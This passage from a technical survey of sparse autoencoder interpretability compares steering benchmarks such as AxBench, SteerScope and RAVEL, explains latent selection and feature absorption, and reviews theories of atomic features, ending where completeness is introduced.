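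Researchers therefore try many strengths and report the best one. Strength values are not comparable between methods. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp latents at values from 100 to 575, while *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses factors of up to 5 for some methods and up to 500 for another. *AxBench* chooses the strength on five instructions per concept and computes the score on five others, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the result. With only five replies to judge by, the chosen strength will often not be the best one.

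### AxBench

*AxBench* takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs, so each concept comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it. It tests 500 concepts per layer in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Methods that need training data get 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. The steered model answers ordinary user instructions unrelated to the concept.

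One of the simplest steering methods is difference-in-means, which needs no SAE. It subtracts the mean activation vector on texts without the concept from the mean on texts with it. Adding the resulting vector, v, to the model's activations steers the model towards the concept. Sparse probing uses the same kind of difference to rank components, but computes it for each component separately.

For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a short prompt telling the steered model to include the concept in its answers. The table shows the combined scores on Gemma-2-9B, out of 2.

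| Method | What it does | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts a written request before the instruction | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains an edit to a small subspace of the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single direction to detect and steer | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | Adds v | 0.322 | 0.158 |
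| SAE | Adds the decoder direction of the latent with the right description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Adds the decoder direction of the latent that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Because no reply can score between 0 and 1, an average of 0.191 means that at least 81% of the SAE-steered replies failed completely on at least one criterion. *AxBench* also tests how well each method detects the concepts. Difference-in-means is among the best methods at detection, and SAEs are again not competitive.

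How bad this is for SAEs depends on the comparison. Prompting is the right comparison for anyone who just wants a model to talk about baseball. But Jørgensen and Hansen object that developers train these models to follow written instructions, which gives prompting a large advantage, and that prompting reveals nothing about the model's components. Difference-in-means is a fairer comparison because it also adds a single fixed direction at the same layer. It clearly outperforms the SAE at layer 20 but only slightly at layer 31, and it has the advantage of 144 labeled texts for each concept.

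As with automated interpretability, a low score can come from a bad description of a good latent, such as one labeled "baseball" that promotes talk of sports in general. SAE-A was meant to help by ignoring the description and choosing the latent that best separates the labeled texts. It did no better, which suggests that a latent that detects a concept well is not necessarily good for steering.

In a small check of the judge, five people each scored 30 replies. Their scores correlated at 0.58 with the judge's and 0.57 with each other's. The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but people do not agree very closely on these scores.

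### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad and colleagues blame the choice of latents. They distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which push the model towards particular words. To find the second kind, they first use vocabulary projection to list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. They then run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent strongly amplified. The output score is based on the listed token that now ranks highest in the model's predictions. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

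$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\, p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

A score near 1 means amplifying the latent makes the model almost certain to produce one of the latent's own tokens. The "hair" latent scores 0.81. A latent that fires on the word "primary" scores 0.000005, and amplifying it only makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

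They also define an input score, the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on the same list of 20. Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and 9B, high input scores were typical of the first half of the model and high output scores were typical of the last third. Few latents scored high on both. This could explain why SAE-A did not help, since it selects latents by what activates them.

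When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9, the steered texts contained about twice as many of the listed tokens as before. That is partly built in, because the output score already measures whether a latent promotes those tokens. A more independent test is *AxBench*, where they report a two- to threefold improvement:

| Latents used for SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
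|---|---|---|
| All, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Much of this improvement did not come from the selection. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the gain already appeared in the rerun with all latents. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could be responsible. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini.

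They also combined the scores in a different order. *AxBench* takes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages, while Arad and colleagues average each of the three scores over a concept's replies and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose half of the replies are about the concept but ignore the instruction (2, 0, 2), and the other half follow the instruction but leave out the concept (0, 2, 2). Every reply has a zero among its scores, so the *AxBench* result is 0. Under Arad and colleagues' method, the averages are 1, 1 and 2, and the result is their harmonic mean, 1.2. Averaging first can raise the result but never lower it, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

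Selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with the paper's own rerun. This still seems a real effect, but it came from dropping the concepts whose latents had low output scores, while the other methods had to steer towards all 500 concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the descriptions instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, and used the users' tags as labels. For each tag-latent pair, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent fires predicts the tag. They dropped latents with very low output scores and kept the 50 best pairs per forum. For several forums, steering with these latents did about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA result, but worse than prompting.

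That comparison has a similar weakness. The LoRA result comes from *AxBench*'s original concepts, while the latents were tested on Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored better on the tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, so the tags were probably easier, and LoRA might well have scored better on them too. The concept score alone is more convincing. Latents with the new labels scored nearly as high as prompting on it, while latents with Neuronpedia descriptions scored far lower, so many of the old descriptions were probably wrong about what the latents do.

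It is surprising that the output score mattered little here. Leaving it out made the results only modestly worse, so Jørgensen and Hansen got good steering latents from activations alone, which SAE-A had failed to do. One possible reason is that SAE-A has to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while their method can keep the best matches and ignore the rest. Both replies to *AxBench* therefore show that SAEs contain latents that steer well. Neither shows that an SAE has a good latent for a concept that someone else has chosen. (Whether easily described latents steer better in general is a separate question, which Wang, Hu and colleagues tested on 90 SAEs.)

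Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a more general way to select latents by their effects. Let F be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and let Δ be the change that an intervention makes to the activations H. For a small change, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

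where ∇F is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to each entry of the activations. One backward pass per prompt is enough to estimate this for every latent, whereas the output score needs a separate forward pass for each latent. But the researcher has to specify the output of interest in advance.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on activations ranked one latent first out of 39, but removing it hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Across four models, the gradient estimate correctly predicted the direction of such effects in 91–97% of cases where there was any effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

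The estimate becomes unreliable when the intervention is strong. When Guo and colleagues pushed a latent by its highest observed activation, the estimate still usually had the right sign. At five times that strength, it was off by more than half in most cases. Testing strong steering therefore still requires running the model.

### Side effects that AxBench misses

*AxBench* does not test whether steering towards baseball makes a model worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with dangerous requests. Yang and colleagues built the SteerScope benchmark, which measures the concept score and eleven possible side effects, including changes in general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Each side effect is scored as the change from the unsteered model, as a fraction of the metric's range, and the composite is the unweighted average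 of all eleven.

They tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and 9B and plotted the concept score against the composite at every strength. The effect and the side effects generally grew together. Any method that edits activations and had a higher concept score than prompting also had larger side effects. The strongest method, A-PSR, trains steering vectors for every layer and varies their strength from token to token. It beats prompting on *AxBench*'s combined score. On the 9B model it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, but the eleven side-effect metrics got worse by an average of 12% of their range.

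The table shows some of their results for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. The first three columns of numbers show changes on the 0–2 scale for English instructions. The last column shows the share of the improvement in the combined score that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss | Kept in other languages |
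|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Difference-in-means steering damages the replies nearly as much as it increases the concept's presence in them. Yang and colleagues omitted SAE steering from these results because they left out methods that improved the combined score by less than 0.1. Like *AxBench*, they chose latents whose descriptions matched the concept or that detected it best, so the omission isn't evidence against choosing latents by their effect on the output.

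A composite score built from eleven metrics depends on how they are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat prompting on both the concept score and the composite. With all weightings equally likely, this happened in less than 0.2% of draws. With most of the weight on a few metrics, it happened in 11% of draws for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two capabilities could therefore reasonably prefer a method other than prompting.

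The composite counts improvements as negative damage, so they can cancel out real losses. Some weak interventions did improve the model's performance on tasks unrelated to the concept. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gains disappeared or turned into losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction. If any small disturbance had helped, reversing the direction would have helped too. These directions seem to carry something besides the concept, which is a failure of disentanglement even when the test score goes up.

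Other newer benchmarks change different parts of the procedure. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) fixes one setting per method and tests control, preserved abilities and robustness without retuning, as a company using the method would have to. *Steerable by Design* (2026) keeps *AxBench*'s three scores but reports the concept score as the effect and combines the other two into a cost. Separate effect and cost scores are easier to interpret than a single number because they would distinguish strengths 20 and 40 in the invented example above.

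### RAVEL: moving Paris to Japan

Open-ended replies need a judge, and it is hard to list everything that should stay the same in them. *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, 2024) avoids both problems by using facts with short answers. An entity such as Paris has several attributes, including its country and language, and the test is to change one without changing the others.

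In the version that Karvonen and colleagues built into SAEBench, changing the country of Paris works like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt about Paris and on one about Tokyo, and encode the activation vectors at the two city names with the SAE.
2. Train a mask m that has a 1 for each latent to be swapped and a 0 for every other latent. The training looks for a mask that changes the country and nothing else.
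3. Replace the selected latents of Paris with their values from Tokyo:

$$h'_j = m_j\, h_j(\text{Tokyo}) + (1 - m_j)\, h_j(\text{Paris})$$

4. Decode the result, put it back into the model at the word "Paris", and let the model complete the prompts.

The model should now complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", and "People in Paris speak the language" with "French". The cause score is the share of swaps after which the target attribute has the source's value. The isolation score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same. The final score is their average:

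$$\text{disentanglement} = \frac{\text{cause} + \text{isolation}}{2}$$

If the country changes in 80% of the swaps and 90% of the other answers survive, the score is 0.85.

The RAVEL score is an ordinary average of the cause and isolation scores, so an intervention can fail completely on one and still score 0.5. An empty mask changes nothing, so its cause score is 0 and its isolation score is 1. A mask that swaps every latent replaces all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's, which gives a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Both masks average 0.5, whereas a harmonic mean would give them 0. A RAVEL score of 0.6 is therefore only a little better than doing nothing, and papers should report the cause and isolation scores separately.

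RAVEL is stricter than *AxBench* about side effects, because the language of Paris is closely tied to its country, and an edit to the country can easily change the language too. It is more lenient about the choice of components. The mask can include many latents, chosen using labeled examples, so a high score shows that some group of latents separates country from language, but not necessarily that there is a single "country" latent.

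The original benchmark compared five families of methods on Llama-2-7B. The best was a version of distributed alignment search, which learns a new subspace of the activation vector for each attribute instead of choosing among existing components. It was trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others. As in *AxBench*, the best method was trained directly for the task. An SAE's task is harder because it must learn useful components before anyone has named the attribute.

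SAEBench's unlearning test applies the same idea to removal. It suppresses latents that are active on text about dangerous biology, then gives the model multiple-choice questions on that subject and on unrelated ones. Damaging the whole model would also lower its biology score, so a drop in that score counts only at settings that leave accuracy on the unrelated questions nearly unchanged. Unlike an average, this rule doesn't let a large effect make up for large side effects.

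### What successful steering proves

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that steering can confirm a latent's label because it is an experiment. A quirk of the dataset might explain why a latent is active on baseball posts, but not why amplifying it makes the model write about baseball. This is a good argument that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't establish whether the model itself uses the direction that way.

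Suppose a model's output is x₁ + x₃, where the third coordinate, x₃, is 0 on all natural text. Increasing x₃ reliably increases the output, so steering works, but x₃ plays no part in what the model normally does. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which natural text never varies, observations on natural text can't determine even whether the effect is positive or negative. In their own data, nearly all of the average steering change lay outside the directions in which the observed prompts differed. However, they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, which cover only a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions.

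This problem is worst at high strengths. In their *AxBench* runs, Arad and colleagues tried strengths up to 100 times the activation of the most active latent, far beyond anything in normal text. Steering is better evidence about the model's own computation if it works with values the latent takes naturally, as in a swap.

A direction can also steer well without being a clean component. A difference-in-means direction contains everything that differs on average between two sets of texts, and it still beats single latents on *AxBench*. If a decoder direction mixes "baseball" and "summer", amplifying it may well produce enough text about baseball to get a high score from the judge. The summer part lowers the score only if it worsens something the benchmark measures.

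A good latent may still steer poorly. The "primary" latent, for example, responds very consistently to one word, and the model may combine that information with other latents in later layers. In that case, amplifying the latent alone would have little effect that a reader could recognize.

Finally, successfully steering a concept doesn't show that the chosen latents are the only ones that represent it. In the earlier example of sixteen narrow latents for French, amplifying one might make the model answer in French, but switching it off would leave the other fifteen, and the model could go on using French almost as before. Similarly, in RAVEL, the swapped latents may be strong enough to make the model answer "Japan" while other latents still encode that Paris is in France.

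## Atomicity: can a component be divided further?

A component that mixes "baseball" with "summer" can steer well and detect baseball posts well. None of the metrics so far tests whether such a component can be divided into parts. An explanation of a model's computation that relies on a mixed component doesn't show which of its parts contributed to the computation.

### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of components canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no equally good alternative, and a complete set leaves out nothing that the model uses. No component of an atomic set can be divided into simpler meaningful ones. Researchers first hoped that neurons and attention heads would be canonical, and later that a large enough SAE would be.

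Atomicity is easy to confuse with monosemanticity, which only requires a component to respond to one coherent concept. A latent that activates only on text about Albert Einstein is monosemantic, unlike a neuron that fires on both academic citations and Korean text. But the latent would not be atomic if its decoder direction were a sum of directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person", which many other latents also contain.

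Automated interpretability can't detect this. "Mentions of Einstein" predicts the latent's activations very well whether or not its direction has ingredients.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Splitting happens when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a small dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a dictionary with two latents for words that start with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. They consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless because the parts are easy to recognize.

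Absorption is worse because a latent fails to fire on some inputs that have the feature it otherwise detects. In one Gemma-2-2B dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detects words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short". Another latent fires on "short" instead, and its decoder direction includes a little of the "starts with S" direction.

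The sparsity penalty causes this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for the word contains s + t, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

$$s + t = 1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot t = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first way uses two latents with a total activation of 2. The second uses one latent with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second is sparser, so training pushes toward it. The "starts with S" latent must then stay off on "short".

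Absorption can occur even when an SAE has enough latents to represent every feature. In a toy model with four features, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate if the specific one was present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

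Composition merges two features, neither of which implies the other, into one latent. For example, a dictionary may have a separate latent for each combination of color and shape. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by taking the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the most similar other decoder direction in the dictionary, then averaging over all latents. A high average suggests that many latents share component features.

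### Measuring absorption with first letters

SAEBench measures absorption on spelling, where the right answers are known. The test works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", after a few completed examples, and record the activation vector at the word.
2. Train an ordinary linear probe for each letter. Its direction, p, shows where the model represents that letter.
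3. Use k-sparse probes to find the letter's main latents.
4. On each word that the ordinary probe classifies correctly, compute how much each latent contributes along the letter's direction. For latent j this is c_j = h_j (d_j · p), its activation times the overlap between its decoder direction and p.
5. Compare the main latents with any others that contribute to the same direction.

Leaving aside some thresholds, the score for a word is the share that comes from the other, absorbing latents:

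$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{absorbing}} c_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{absorbing}} c_j + \sum_{j \in \text{main}} c_j}$$

If the main latents contribute 3 units and a "short" latent contributes 1, the score is 0.25. If the main latents are inactive, it is 1. Karvonen and colleagues added partial scores because they had manually found cases that the original metric missed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the test with up to three absorbing latents per word, each with a cosine similarity to p of at least 0.1. It averages the scores over words and then over letters, skipping letters whose ordinary probe has an F1 score of 0.6 or less.

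A latent that points slightly along p might do so by accident, so Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model uses this part of the "short" latent. The latent's cosine similarity with p is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much along p. Ablating it had a far larger effect on the model's spelling of "short" than ablating any other latent. Once they had removed the part along p, ablating the rest of the latent had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the latent has two ingredients and that the model relies on one of them for spelling. SAEBench's version uses projections that work at every layer, but it doesn't include this causal check.

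Latents with a low absorption score can still mix features. Matryoshka SAEs do best on this metric because each nested part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, which forces the general latents to stay on. But the inner parts are in effect very narrow SAEs, so their latents are especially prone to hedging (mixing in correlated features). Chanin and colleagues conclude that the Matryoshka design reduces absorption at the expense of more hedging. An absorption test would not detect the hedging, since it measures only letter information that has moved into the wrong latents.

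### Decomposing the decoder directions

First letters cover 26 concepts. To look for compounds throughout a dictionary without any labels, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which treats each decoder direction of the original SAE as a data point and rebuilds it from a few meta-latents:

$$d_j \approx \sum_{m} g_{jm}\, u_m$$

Here u_m is the direction of meta-latent m, and g_jm is its activation on latent j. For each latent j, g_jm is zero for all but a few meta-latents.

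The original dictionary, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each latent's direction. Each meta-latent was therefore active for about 85 latents on average, so the meta-SAE couldn't memorize the directions one by one.

Many of the results make sense. The Einstein latent divides into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby includes meta-latents for sports, words starting with R and references to Ireland. Some meta-latents are odder, such as the one for Californian cities in a latent for the Android operating system, though one can guess why.

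To test this more systematically, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe the latents and the meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% for guessing. This shows that the meta-latents carry relevant information, but the test is easy because the four wrong answers came from random latents. A meta-latent described as "sports activities" would often be enough to identify a latent about rugby.

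The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, which shows that the latents share ingredients. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of the variance of another random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Training the meta-latents would raise this figure somewhat, but not to anywhere near 55%.

The other 45% of the variance is unexplained, so the leftover part of a typical direction is about two-thirds as long as the direction itself. It could consist of more shared ingredients, beyond what four meta-latents can capture. It could also be specific to the latent, so that "Einstein" is "scientist" plus "German" plus something found only in Einstein. Replacing the latent with its meta-latents would then lose what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. The experiment therefore supports the claim that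 many latents are not atomic, but not the stronger claim that they are only combinations of simpler ones.

The percentage of variance explained also depends on the size of the meta-SAE. With 49,152 meta-latents, each decoder direction could have its own meta-latent, and the meta-SAE would explain 100% of the variance without dividing any direction into parts. There is no obvious size at which the score measures atomicity itself, so it is only useful for comparing dictionaries under the same settings.

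The decomposition is more convincing because the meta-latents closely resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. The meta-latents therefore correspond to directions that are also useful in a smaller SAE. But this part of the study didn't include an equivalent of the "short" experiment, so we don't know whether GPT-2 uses the "scientist" part of Einstein separately.

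### Training against decomposable latents

If a meta-SAE can detect compounds, it could also help to prevent them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains both SAEs together and penalizes the main one for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs easily:

$$p_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_j - \hat d_j \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where d̂_j is the meta-SAE's reconstruction. The penalty is close to 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds well and close to 0 for one that it can't, and σ² sets how sharply it distinguishes them. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, which keeps adapting to the new directions.

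Levinson measured success by how often pairs of latents fire together. For latents i and j, let n_i and n_j be the number of tokens on which each fires, n_ij the number on which both do, and n the total. The phi coefficient is

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{n\, n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i (n - n_i)\, n_j (n - n_j)}}$$

It is 0 if the latents fire independently and 1 if they always fire together. The measure is the average of |φ| over all pairs. These are the results for GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64:

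| Measure | Ordinary SAE | With penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average \|φ\| | 0.00227 | 0.00210 | −7.5% |
| Fuzzing score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.230 | 0.248 | +7.6% |
| Squared error | 0.097 | 0.107 | +9.3% |
| Increase in the model's loss | 2.5% | 3.1% | +0.6 points |

The drop in co-occurrence is smaller than it looks in the table. Four ordinary SAEs trained from other random starts had an average |φ| of 0.00215, well below the table's baseline. The penalty lowers |φ| by only about 2% relative to that average. This reduction is larger than the differences among the four runs, but the setting with the penalty was also the best of nine on this measure.

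A low |φ| isn't clearly a sign of atomicity. In the toy model of absorption, the general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. A correct dictionary has a φ of 0.40 for this pair, because the general latent fires whenever the specific one does. With absorption, the two latents never fire together and φ is −0.11. Favoring low |φ| would therefore mean choosing the dictionary whose general latent fails to fire when the specific feature is present. Likewise, dividing "Einstein" into "German" and "scientist" would give two latents that often fire together, which would count against the division.

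The improvement in fuzzing scores is better evidence because the training didn't use descriptions, but only 51.6% of matched pairs of latents scored higher with the penalty. In the examples, latents that had mixed different senses of a word were split. A latent for "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too", and a latent in Gemma 2 9B for "cookies" split into one for baked cookies and one for website cookies. The penalty seems to have made these latents more monosemantic, but it is unclear whether it also divides coherent compounds like "Einstein". A direct test would be to train a new meta-SAE on the finished dictionary and measure how much variance it explains.

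### When atoms would be unique

So far, "simpler" has meant whatever a smaller dictionary contains. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead ask under what conditions a single correct set of atoms exists. They assume that a model represents each input x as a sum of atoms,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where a_i is the direction of atom i, z_i(x) ≥ 0 is its activation, and at most K of the M activations are above zero for any input. They need two more assumptions:

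- **The directions are different enough.** No combination of up to 2K atoms may come close to canceling out. Two different sets of K active atoms then never produce the same vector.
- **The inputs are rich enough.** Every group of K atoms has to occur together somewhere, with activations that vary freely.

They prove that the atoms are then unique. Any other dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly, with the same size and the same limit K, contains the same atoms in a different order. No exact dictionary can make do with a lower limit. A smaller one is possible only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many components on one input. (The rival dictionaries must also meet the first assumption.)

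The second assumption rules out compound latents. A compound latent reduces the number of activations if the features it combines consistently occur together in the same proportions, as they may whenever a text mentions Einstein. If the proportions vary freely, no fixed mixture can replace two separate latents. Real text doesn't fully satisfy the assumption, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

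Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second version for hierarchies. If a specific feature c occurs only with a general one g, then for any number λ

$$z_g a_g + z_c a_c = (z_g + \lambda z_c)\, a_g + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_g)$$

so the same vectors have many decompositions. Setting λ = −1 gives absorption. If both activations are 1, the general latent switches off and the specific one takes on its direction. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes the more active of the two. The general latent would then need a negative activation, which SAEs don't allow.

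Positive values of λ are still possible, and they change how much of the general direction the specific latent contains without changing which latents fire on which inputs. So the hierarchical theorem guarantees the right activation patterns but not unique directions. This is a problem for meta-SAEs, which use only the directions. If every mention of Einstein also activates "scientist", there may be no fact about how much "scientist" the Einstein direction contains.

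### The same features in larger dictionaries

Nobody can check the atoms directly, so Peng and colleagues derive predictions about SAEs that are too small to hold all of them. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. Their recovery principle is that a well-trained dictionary of size m, with the right sparsity, contains every atom for which

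$$p_i \geq C \cdot T(m)$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries should thus keep the common atoms they already had and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, since for typical distributions it covers a shrinking fraction of the dictionary, but simulated SAEs recovered many more atoms than it promises.

They tested this on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. The number of active latents, k, rose with dictionary size from 32 to 128, but in a control they gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well. A latent counts as persistent if every larger dictionary has a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

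| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Gemini with k = 128 | Nemotron with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the latents in the dictionaries of size 4,096 reappear in all five larger ones. This is close to the most one could expect, since only 87% of the Gemini latents of that size had a match when the same SAE was retrained from a different random start. At 32,768 latents, only 55% had a match after retraining. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

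The most surprising prediction is that general features lost to splitting should come back in larger dictionaries. The table below tracks how many words with four particular beginnings activate the Gemini latent that best detects words starting with A.

| Latents | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

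A tiny dictionary has one latent for the whole "a" family. A medium one has a separate latent for each member, such as "ab", "ap" and "as", and the directions of these latents contain some of the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. A large dictionary has room to represent the general feature and its members separately.

However, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had 128 active latents, so the general feature may have returned more because of the higher k than because of the larger dictionary. This fits the earlier toy-model result that an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0 is too low.

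Persistence also measures stability more directly than it measures atomicity. If "Einstein" is a useful compound in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, it may well remain useful in a larger one and so count as persistent. Under the theory, stable latents should be atoms, but stable compounds would produce the same percentages.

### How far the two results conflict

The two studies seem to disagree about what large dictionaries contain, but they studied very different vectors. Leask and colleagues found that the dictionaries consist of compounds, using GPT-2's residual stream at single tokens. Peng and colleagues found that they approach the true atoms, using embeddings of whole texts, and name residual streams as the natural next thing to test.

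Sparsity differed too. The GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, but their L0 stayed between 35 and 44. According to the atomic theory, that L0 may be too low, in which case the meta-SAE could have found molecules that would break up at a higher L0. Its finding would still be correct for those dictionaries, but it wouldn't show that SAEs in general fail to find atoms.

The disagreement over absorption is harder to resolve. Chanin and colleagues tested many SAE sizes and sparsities and concluded that changing these is unlikely to be enough to prevent absorption. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a toy setting with a latent for every feature. This proof is compatible with the one in the atomic theory because the two make different assumptions. The toy features always fire at strength 1, so the general latent can switch off without causing any error, and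 doing so reduces the penalty. In the atomic theory, the strengths vary and the SAE has only a fixed limit on active latents, so switching one off has no benefit below that limit.

Running the persistence test on residual-stream SAEs with a rising L0 would help show which assumptions fit language models better, as would training a meta-SAE on the embedding dictionaries with 131,072 latents. One existing result hints at what the meta-SAE might find. Among Gemini latents for words beginning with A, the median cosine similarity between decoder directions fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, as one would expect if they no longer shared an ingredient. But k also doubled between these sizes, and this is only one family of features.

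### Features with more than one dimension

Both studies assume that an atom is a single direction, which may be wrong for some features. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the names of the weekdays as a circle. A position on the circle takes two coordinates, and neither means anything alone. The circle is therefore two-dimensional but still atomic, because it has no simpler meaningful parts.

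An SAE can represent a circle only by covering it with several latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that each latent covered one arc. With more latents, the arcs became shorter, and the loss kept falling slowly for dozens of latents. A large dictionary might therefore use most of its latents to cover common shapes more finely instead of representing rare features. In one of the paper's simulations, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

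When the points varied in their distance from the shape's center, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early on. Michaud and colleagues leave open which kind of shape is typical in real models, so it is unclear whether extra latents would stop helping SAEs early there too.

Such latents would make the tests of atomicity misleading. Latents for neighboring arcs have almost the same decoder direction, so the similarity measure in *Tree SAE* would indicate composition. A meta-SAE could reconstruct the latents for all the arcs from a few meta-latents, which would make "Tuesday" look like a compound of other days.

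Peng and colleagues reply that circles are compatible with one-dimensional atoms. They took twelve month-related latents from the largest Gemini dictionary and recorded their activations on the 366 dates of the year. The activations reproduced the circular structure without the decoder directions. But an SAE that had covered a circle with arcs would also have twelve latents that each respond to one part of the year, so this result doesn't settle which description is right.

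*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses small subspaces instead of single directions as SAE components, so one component could hold a whole circle. Such a component would count as atomic if its subspace couldn't be divided into smaller ones that vary independently.

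## Completeness: is anything missing?

A dictionary made entirely of atoms could still leave some of them out. "Completeness" is the usual word for having no such gaps, but researchers use it in three senses:

- A dictionary is complete if it has a component for every feature that the model uses.
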